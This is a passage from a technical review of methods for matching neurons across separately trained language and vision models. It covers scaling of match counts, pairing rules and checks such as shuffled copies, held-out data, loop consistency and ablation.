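where $N$ is the number of neurons and $\kappa$ is a constant. The logarithm means that separating out a badly mixed feature helps more than making a clean one cleaner. The constraint says that the total amount of isolation can grow only in proportion to the number of neurons.

The solution gives the most isolation to the most important features and none beyond a cutoff rank $r_0$:

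$$s_r = \left(\frac{r_0}{r}\right)^{\beta} - 1 \quad \text{for } r < r_0.$$

With $\beta = 2$ and a cutoff of 100, the feature at rank 10 scores 99, the one at rank 50 scores 3 and the one at rank 90 scores 0.23. About 70 features score above 1. With four times as many neurons, the cutoff doubles to about 200 and about 140 features score above 1. In general, the cutoff and the number of features above any fixed score both grow as $N^{1/\beta}$. The measured exponents of 0.5 to 0.7 correspond to $\beta$ from 2 down to about 1.4.

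A well-isolated feature dominates its best neuron in both networks, so the two neurons correlate strongly. If both networks isolate the feature equally well, the correlation is $s/(1+s)$. A score of $s = 1$ gives a correlation of 0.5, so within this model the usual threshold of 0.5 corresponds to neurons that get half of their variance from the shared feature.

Dravid and colleagues also simulated pairs of networks that follow this model. Matching by mutual nearest neighbours recovered exponents within about 0.05 of the theoretical value, so this matching rule can be used to detect such a law where one exists. But nobody has measured $\beta$ in a real network independently of the match counts, so the exponents can't confirm the model. Dravid and colleagues tested another of its predictions, that matched neurons become more selective as networks grow, and found this trend in language and vision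 models.

The model poorly predicts how the number of matches depends on the threshold. It implies that the number of neurons with a correlation above $\rho$ is proportional to $(1-\rho)^{1/\beta}$, so raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.6 should remove only 11% to 14% of the matches. In the GPT2-small models of Nandan and colleagues, the same change removed 58%. Their threshold applies to excess correlation, which corresponds to a higher raw correlation, but even if every neuron had a baseline of 0.3, the predicted loss would be only 29% to 38%. The comparison is rough because Nandan and colleagues used small models and a different matching rule. Still, the model may explain how the number of matches grows better than it explains how strong they are.

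### Looser matching and more data

Dravid and colleagues used a single pairing rule, so they checked how much their results depend on it. They loosened the rule to mutual top-$k$, which keeps a pair if each neuron is among the other's $k$ most similar neurons, and repeated the analysis for Pythia with OPT and for image generators with OpenCLIP. Larger values of $k$ gave more pairs, but the exponents stayed in a narrow range below 1.

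So $k$ changes the constant $c$, and with it the number of matches, but hardly affects $\alpha$, which determines how fast the matching fraction falls as the number of neurons grows. If a looser rule triples the number of pairs at every size, the count still grows about fourfold when the number of neurons grows tenfold. When $k$ is above 1, a neuron can be in several pairs, so the number of pairs divided by the number of neurons is no longer the fraction of neurons that match.

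This check covers only one kind of leniency. Top-$k$ rules use only the rank of each similarity, so a pair with a correlation of 0.2 can count as a match for any $k$. If the typical correlation of mutual pairs changes with model size, a correlation threshold could give a different exponent.

Dravid and colleagues tested the effect of the amount of text by matching Pythia-6.9B with OPT-6.7B on increasing numbers of tokens, from 10³ to 10⁸. At each step they compared the set of matched neurons with the set from the step before. These sets became more alike as the number of tokens grew, and they chose 10 million tokens as a compromise between stability and computing time. Matching two of the largest models takes eight processors about 24 hours.

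This check covered one model size, and the number of tokens needed may grow with the model. In larger models, the shared neurons respond more often to specialized text such as code and mathematics. Mathematics makes up about 3% of the probe text, or about 300,000 of 10 million tokens, and a neuron for a rare mathematical pattern may be active on very few of those. If larger models have more such neurons, a fixed number of tokens would give less reliable matches for the largest models, which could shift the exponent in either direction.

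The image results were more settled. For one pair of small models, the number of matches levelled off by 50,000 images, and further images hardly changed which neurons matched. Dravid and colleagues also used OpenCLIP and DINOv2 to test whether generated images give different matches from real ones. Generated images gave about 93% as many matches, and the two sets of matches had a Jaccard index of about 0.8. So for every 100 matches found with real images, generated images reproduced about 86, missed about 14 and added about 7 new ones.

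### One layer or all layers

Li and colleagues compared each neuron only with neurons in the same layer, while the later studies searched the whole network. Under best match, searching more layers can raise a neuron's score but not lower it. Under mutual nearest neighbours, a wider search can also remove a match. Suppose A1 and B1 are each other's best match within layer 3, with a correlation of 0.6. If a neuron in A's layer 4 has a correlation of 0.7 with B1, A1 loses its match with B1 when the search covers all layers.

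Whether all layers or only nearby ones are compared probably matters little for the seed studies, because Gurnee and colleagues found that the most similar neurons tend to be at similar depths. They suggest comparing only adjacent layers in larger models to save computation. Comparing each of GPT2-medium's 24 layers with only its counterpart in the other model and the layers next to that counterpart would leave 70 of the 576 pairs of layers, or about 12% of the work.

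Searching only at corresponding depths is riskier for models from different families, which may have different numbers of layers and may compute the same feature at different depths. Dravid and colleagues found matched neurons throughout the networks, but their distribution across depth varied with model size. In Pythia-6.9B, for example, they were more concentrated in the early layers than they were in some of the other models. A depth-restricted search could therefore miss a different share of the matches at each size.

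When two models differ in size, the matched fraction also depends on which model's neuron count is the denominator. If a model with 40,000 neurons and one with 80,000 have 4,000 mutual pairs, the matched neurons are 10% of the first model's and 5% of the second's. Dravid and colleagues avoid the choice by fitting the number of matches against the average size of the two models.

### Averaging over partners or requiring all of them

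A study that compares one network with several others can average over the partners, as Gurnee and colleagues did, or judge each one separately, as Nandan and colleagues did. *Rosetta Neurons* instead required a match in every partner. Suppose a neuron has excess correlations of 0.80, 0.75, 0.70 and 0.20 with its best matches in four partner networks, and the threshold is 0.5. Its average is 0.61, so it passes under averaging but fails if every partner has to match.

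This stricter test reduces the match fraction more when the partner networks match different neurons. If each of four partners matches 5% of a network's neurons, 5% pass when the four sets are identical, but fewer than one neuron in 100,000 passes when the sets are unrelated. The GPT-2 seeds are much closer to the first case, since a universal neuron's best and worst partners differed by only 0.105 on average.

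Partner models may agree less when they come from different families. When Dravid and colleagues required matches in two other families, the counts fell, but the curves still followed a power law with an exponent below 1. A stricter top-$k$ rule also lowered the counts without changing the general trend.

### Are the two falling fractions the same finding?

In both the GPT-2 seed study and the study by Dravid and colleagues, larger models have a smaller fraction of matching neurons, but in the GPT-2 study the number of matches also falls. GPT2-small has about 1,530 universal neurons, while GPT2-medium has 1,253 despite having 2.7 times as many neurons. In the power-law curves, the number of matches always grows, but more slowly than the number of neurons.

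A power law through the two GPT-2 points would have an exponent of about −0.2. If Pythia-160M replaced GPT2-small, the exponent would be about 1.0, so the fraction would rise with model size instead of falling. Two models are too few to fit a power law, but the comparison shows that the apparent effect of size depends heavily on GPT2-small.

A rising baseline or the near-duplicate neurons in GPT2-small could have contributed to the drop in GPT-2. Neither explanation applies to the result from Dravid and colleagues, who subtract no baseline and match each neuron at most once.

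The two results are therefore better treated separately. Dravid and colleagues have good evidence that the fraction of mutual nearest neighbours falls with model size across model families. The GPT-2 result shows that one small model has more universal neurons than one medium-sized model, and the difference may have little to do with size.

Van der Wal and colleagues released models that differ only in seed and size, with ten seeds at each of five sizes, which gives 45 pairs of networks per size. Applying both mutual nearest neighbours and excess correlation to the same pairs would directly test whether the matched fraction falls with size within one family, and whether the answer depends on which rule is used.

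## How can a proposed match be checked?

Nobody knows the true partners of neurons in separately trained networks. Changing the threshold or the pairing rule changes how many neurons count as matched, but it can't show whether a particular pair is right. Researchers therefore need evidence that wasn't used to compute the matching score. Each of the four checks below detects a different kind of error.

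### Planting a known answer

If we copy a network and shuffle the copy's neurons, moving their weights with them, the copy computes the same function and we know every neuron's true partner. A matching method that can't restore the original order has a fault in its search or its code.

Horioka, Chiba and Uranishi (2026), in *Progressive Permutation Alignment with Temperature-Controlled Spectral Sharpening*, ran this test on neural radiance fields, networks that each store one 3D scene and render it from any viewpoint. They then matched pairs of these networks trained from different starting weights. Because the correct matching for such pairs is unknown, they averaged the two networks' weights and measured how well the averaged network rendered the scene, in decibels (higher is better).

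| Method | Neurons restored in a shuffled copy | Picture quality after averaging two separately trained networks |
|---|---|---|
| No matching | – | 6.2 |
| OT4P, which searches by gradient steps | 99.2% | 6.2 |
| Weight matching | 100% | 11.1 |
| Horioka and colleagues' method | 100% | 14.4 |

A method should be able to match a network perfectly to a shuffled copy of itself, but passing this test doesn't show that it can match independently trained networks. OT4P nearly solved the shuffled-copy problem but was useless on independently trained networks. Weight matching solved the shuffled-copy problem perfectly, but on independently trained networks it did clearly worse than the new method, which settles the pairing gradually instead of fixing it early. Matching by activations did better there than all three, at 16.2.

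Adding noise makes the test harder. De Sousa Trias, Mitrea and colleagues (2023), in *Find the Lady*, shuffled one layer in each of nine networks, added random noise to its weights, and matched neurons by the cosine similarity of their weights. When the noise varied as much as the weights, they matched every neuron correctly in eight of the nine networks. With ten times as much noise, the share they matched correctly ranged from 5% to 100%.

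Independent noise is still an easy test to pass, at least for activation matching. Suppose we add noise to a copied neuron's activations until the copy correlates at only 0.5 with the original. If the original correlates at 0.9 with another neuron in its layer, the copy correlates at about 0.45 with that other neuron. On 10,000 independent inputs, the sampling error in the gap between 0.5 and 0.45 is only about 0.004, so the method will almost always pick the right partner.

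Some neurons in separately trained networks may have no partner, which adding noise doesn't reproduce. We can test this case by replacing 300 neurons in a shuffled copy of a 1,000-neuron layer with neurons from an unrelated network. A one-to-one assignment between the original layer and the altered copy still pairs all 1,000 neurons, so at least 300 pairs are false. The number of false pairs above the threshold shows how often the method accepts a false match.

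### Testing the pairs on new data

A neuron's best match is the one with the highest correlation among thousands of candidates, so part of that correlation is due to chance. To remove this effect, we can choose the partners on one half of the probe data and compute their correlations on the other half. In the earlier example of neurons active on 5 of 1,000 inputs, sharing one active input gave two unrelated neurons a correlation of 0.20. On new inputs their correlation would average zero, while a real pair would keep most of its correlation.

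The halves should contain different texts. If they contain different tokens from the same texts, a chance overlap involving a neuron that stays active throughout a text can appear in both halves. Even with different texts in each half, a match may hold only for one kind of data, such as a French neuron paired with a Romance-language neuron on text without Spanish or Italian. Detecting this requires a different dataset. Mahner and colleagues used photographs of cluttered real-world scenes to recalculate how widely other models share each model's dimensions, and the new ranking of models had a correlation of 0.81 with the old one.

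Dravid and colleagues ran a similar test on a single neuron from Pythia-6.9B that responds to JavaScript and has a match in OPT. They used its activations to pick JavaScript functions out of a collection of code in several languages, which was a different dataset from the one used for matching. The neuron's selection had an F1 score of 0.98 (1 means that it found all the JavaScript and nothing else), compared with 0.09 for an unmatched neuron that also responds to JavaScript and 0.06 for random selection.

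This is good evidence that the neuron responds to JavaScript in general. It is weaker evidence for the match, because the same test was not run on the partner neuron in OPT. A result from one hand-picked neuron also can't be generalized to thousands of others.

### Comparing a network with itself

A low score can mean that two networks differ or that the method couldn't have scored much higher even if the networks were identical. We can distinguish these cases by comparing a network with itself. Mahner and colleagues did this for their dimensions by running their analysis twice on the same model.

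Matching a network A to itself can estimate the highest match fraction a method could achieve. Correlating A's neurons directly on the same inputs is uninformative, since every neuron correlates perfectly with itself. One alternative is to describe each neuron in A by its correlations with all the neurons of a third network, computed separately on each half of the data. We then match the two sets of descriptions and count how many neurons are matched to themselves. If 90% are, a match fraction of 45% between A and another network B by the same method is half of what was achievable.

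With excess correlation, a network can be compared with itself on the same data, because even an identical copy scores below 1 once the rotated baseline is subtracted. Comparing GPT2-medium with itself would show how many of its 98,304 neurons could have passed the threshold, which would help in interpreting the 1.27% that did.

### Following matches around a loop

With three networks, we can match A to B, B to C and C back to A, and see whether each neuron returns to itself. Suppose each network has three neurons, and A and B have these correlations:

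| | B1 | B2 | B3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | 0.84 | −0.29 | 0.45 |
| A2 | 0.45 | 0.84 | −0.29 |
| A3 | −0.29 | 0.45 | 0.84 |

B and C have the same correlations, with B1 closest to C1 and so on. A and C have these:

| | C1 | C2 | C3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | 0.45 | −0.29 | 0.84 |
| A2 | 0.84 | 0.45 | −0.29 |
| A3 | −0.29 | 0.84 | 0.45 |

All the pairing rules agree on every table, and every chosen pair has a correlation of 0.84. But following the matches from network A to B to C and back to A takes A1 to B1, then to C1, then to A2. The same loop takes A2 to A3 and A3 to A1, so no neuron returns to itself after one loop.

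These numbers are possible because the three layers hold the same information in rotated coordinates. B is A's layer turned by 40° around an axis equally far from all three neurons, and C is B's layer turned by another 40°. A third 40° turn brings the total to 120°, which maps each neuron exactly onto the next one. Comparing only A and B would show three good matches, but following the matches around the loop shows that the networks share a space and no individual neurons.

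If the neurons within each layer are uncorrelated, a loop must close when its first two correlations are both above about 0.92. If either is lower, the loop can fail to close. Loops also rarely close by chance. A random reordering leaves one neuron in its place on average, however wide the layer is, so a few hundred closed loops in a layer of 3,072 neurons would be strong evidence that the matches are not random.

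*Joint Deep Multi-Graph Matching and 3D Geometry Learning* (2021), which matches points between photographs, turns this into a score. It combines two of the three pairings to predict the third and reports the percentage of pairs that agree, which is 0% in the example. When some neurons have no match, we can use the definition in *Fast, Accurate and Memory-Efficient Partial Permutation Synchronization* (2022), under which a loop is consistent if, whenever two of its three links exist, the third does too. For larger groups of networks, it is enough to check every triple (ten for five seeds), since *Unsupervised Deep Graph Matching Based on Cycle Consistency* (2023) notes that if all triples are consistent, all longer loops are too.

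*C²M³* (Crisostomi, Fumero and colleagues, 2024) points out that even with two networks, matching A to B by weights need not give the reverse of matching B to A. Git Re-Basin also processes the layers in a random order, and the accuracy of the merged network varied by up to 10% depending on that order. The C²M³ method guarantees that following its matches around any loop of networks returns each neuron to itself, so a closed loop is not evidence that its matches are correct.

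Loops also miss errors that all the networks share. If each network has a neuron for capital letters and another for the start of a sentence, and the method swaps them in two of the three comparisons, the loop can still close.

### Do selective neurons match better?

Real matches should be associated with some property of neurons that the matching didn't use. *Complete or Sparse* tests selectivity, using an automated score that is high when a neuron responds to one coherent kind of input. It scores each neuron's match by the neuron's highest absolute correlation with any unit in another system, so strong negative correlations count too, unlike in the seed studies.

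The two scores were positively related in all twelve directed comparisons between four vision models (VGG-19, ResNet-50 and two vision transformers) tested on 50,000 photographs. The relation was weaker among three language models (GPT-2, Pythia-70M and TinyLlama) tested on 100,000 common words, given one at a time.

The study also used recordings from two macaques that saw 3,200 images. The recordings came from the inferior temporal cortex, a brain area involved in recognizing objects. The scores were positively correlated in both directions, at 0.16 for one animal's 110 neurons and 0.14 for the other's 58. With so few neurons, neither correlation is statistically significant (p = 0.10 and p = 0.31), so the data are consistent with the prediction but barely support it.

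The matching score has no shuffled or rotated baseline, even though unrelated sparse neurons can correlate by chance. If a vision neuron is equally active on 50 of the 50,000 photographs and silent on the rest, its best match among 2,048 unrelated, equally sparse neurons will typically share two of those photographs, for a correlation of 0.04. Neurons that are active on most photographs would reach about 0.02. This difference is probably too small to explain the vision results, but it could be larger in the language models. There, a neuron active on only 10 of the 100,000 words will usually have a correlation of 0.10 with its best unrelated match, compared with about 0.01 for dense neurons.

 

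Partial overlap is a bigger concern than chance overlap, because two selective neurons that share one rare feature and differ in everything else can have a Pearson correlation of 0.5 or more. Neurons that respond moderately to many things can't reach a high correlation by sharing a single feature. Shuffling the photographs would remove chance overlap but not this effect. A fairer test would compare selective and unselective neurons that are active equally often, and subtract a rotated baseline.

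Two other studies suggest that sparse activity isn't the whole explanation. Mahner and colleagues corrected their scores for how many images each dimension is active on, and people still found the widely shared dimensions much easier to interpret. Raters saw no common theme in 78% of the least shared dimensions, compared with 4% of the most shared.

Dravid and colleagues measured selectivity without using activations. For each Pythia neuron, they compared its outgoing weights with the direction that represents each token in the vocabulary, then calculated how concentrated the neuron's effect was on a few tokens. The effects of matched neurons became more concentrated as the models grew, while the average concentration for unmatched neurons stayed near zero. Sparse activations can't inflate this measure directly, though neurons that are rarely active may also tend to have specialized effects.

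### Tracking and silencing universal neurons

Nandan and colleagues asked whether universal neurons stay universal during training, and whether the network depends on them. They compared one GPT2-small model with four others at 100,000, 200,000 and 300,000 training steps, and called a neuron universal if its excess correlation was above 0.5.

Over 80% of the neurons that were universal at one checkpoint were still universal at the next. The figure was lowest in the middle layers and above 90% in layers 10 and 11, close to the output. About 5% of neurons were universal at any time, so by chance only about 5% would have stayed universal. Still, up to about a third of the universal neurons at 200,000 steps were new.

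Persistence is weaker evidence for the matches than it seems, because the checkpoints come from the same training runs and a neuron at 200,000 steps keeps most of its behaviour from 100,000 steps. Nandan and colleagues also tested only whether a neuron stayed universal. Counting how many neurons kept the same partner would be a much stricter test on the same data.

To see whether universal neurons matter, they set the outputs of all of them to zero. This caused a substantial rise in the model's loss (its prediction error) and a substantial change in its next-token probabilities. Silencing the non-universal neurons changed little at any checkpoint. The paper shows the sizes of these effects only in graphs. When they silenced universal neurons one layer at a time, those in the first layer had by far the largest effect.

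The result for the non-universal neurons is hard to believe as described. At 300,000 steps, almost 35,000 of GPT2-small's 36,864 neurons are non-universal, so the model would have to work nearly as well with the other 2,100 or so as with all of them.

Nandan and colleagues also didn't match the controls to the universal neurons in number or activation size, describing them only as non-universal. The layer-by-layer experiment compares neurons within the same layer, but the two groups still differ in number and activation size.

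Activation size matters because zero may be an unusual value for a neuron. Suppose a neuron's activation is always between 4.9 and 5.1. It carries almost no information about the input, but setting it to zero shifts the next layer's inputs by about 5 times its outgoing weights. Replacing it with its average of 5 would change almost nothing. If universal neurons have larger average activations than the controls, part of the effect of setting them to zero could come from this shift.

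Other ablation studies use stricter controls. *On the Analogy between Human Brain and LLMs* (2025) silenced 5,228 neurons that it had linked to grammar, 1.1% of a model's total, and the next word changed grammatical category 41.2% of the time. Silencing the same number of random neurons in each layer changed it about 3.6% of the time. The difference therefore can't be explained by how many neurons were silenced or which layers they were in, but it could still be due to the size of their activations.

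### From a shared response to a shared effect

Even a perfect ablation study of this kind would show only that universal neurons matter within each network, not that matched neurons do the same thing. Correlation compares when neurons are active, but their effects depend on their outgoing weights. Suppose neuron A1 in network A and neuron B1 in network B both respond to French text, with a correlation of 0.95. A1's outgoing weights make French words more likely, while B1's are close to zero because network B passes the same information on through other neurons. Silencing A1 would then change the output, but silencing B1 would have almost no effect, even though their activations match closely.

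How widely a feature is shared is also a poor indicator of its importance. Mahner and colleagues removed each dimension in turn and measured how much worse the remaining dimensions reproduced the model's similarities between images. The drop in accuracy was almost unrelated to how widely other models shared the dimension (rank correlation 0.01).

To show that A1 and B1 have a shared effect, an experiment would have to silence A1 in network A and B1 in network B on the same new texts, and record how much the score of every possible next token changes. It should silence each neuron by setting it to its average value instead of zero. Models that differ only in seed have the same vocabulary, so we can correlate the two lists of changes token by token.

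The experiment also needs a control neuron for each pair, taken from B1's layer and active about as often and as strongly as B1. If the changes from silencing A1 correlate at 0.8 with those from silencing B1, but at 0.1 with those from silencing the control, A1 and B1 have similar effects as well as similar responses. If both correlations are 0.7, the agreement between A1 and B1 probably reflects an effect of silencing almost any neuron in that layer.

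This test can miss a correct match when a network has near-copies of a neuron. If B has three neurons for French, silencing B1 may change little because the other two still supply the signal, and the pair would fail the test even though B1 does the same job as A1. Researchers would then have to silence the whole group in each network, which again requires deciding which neurons belong to it.
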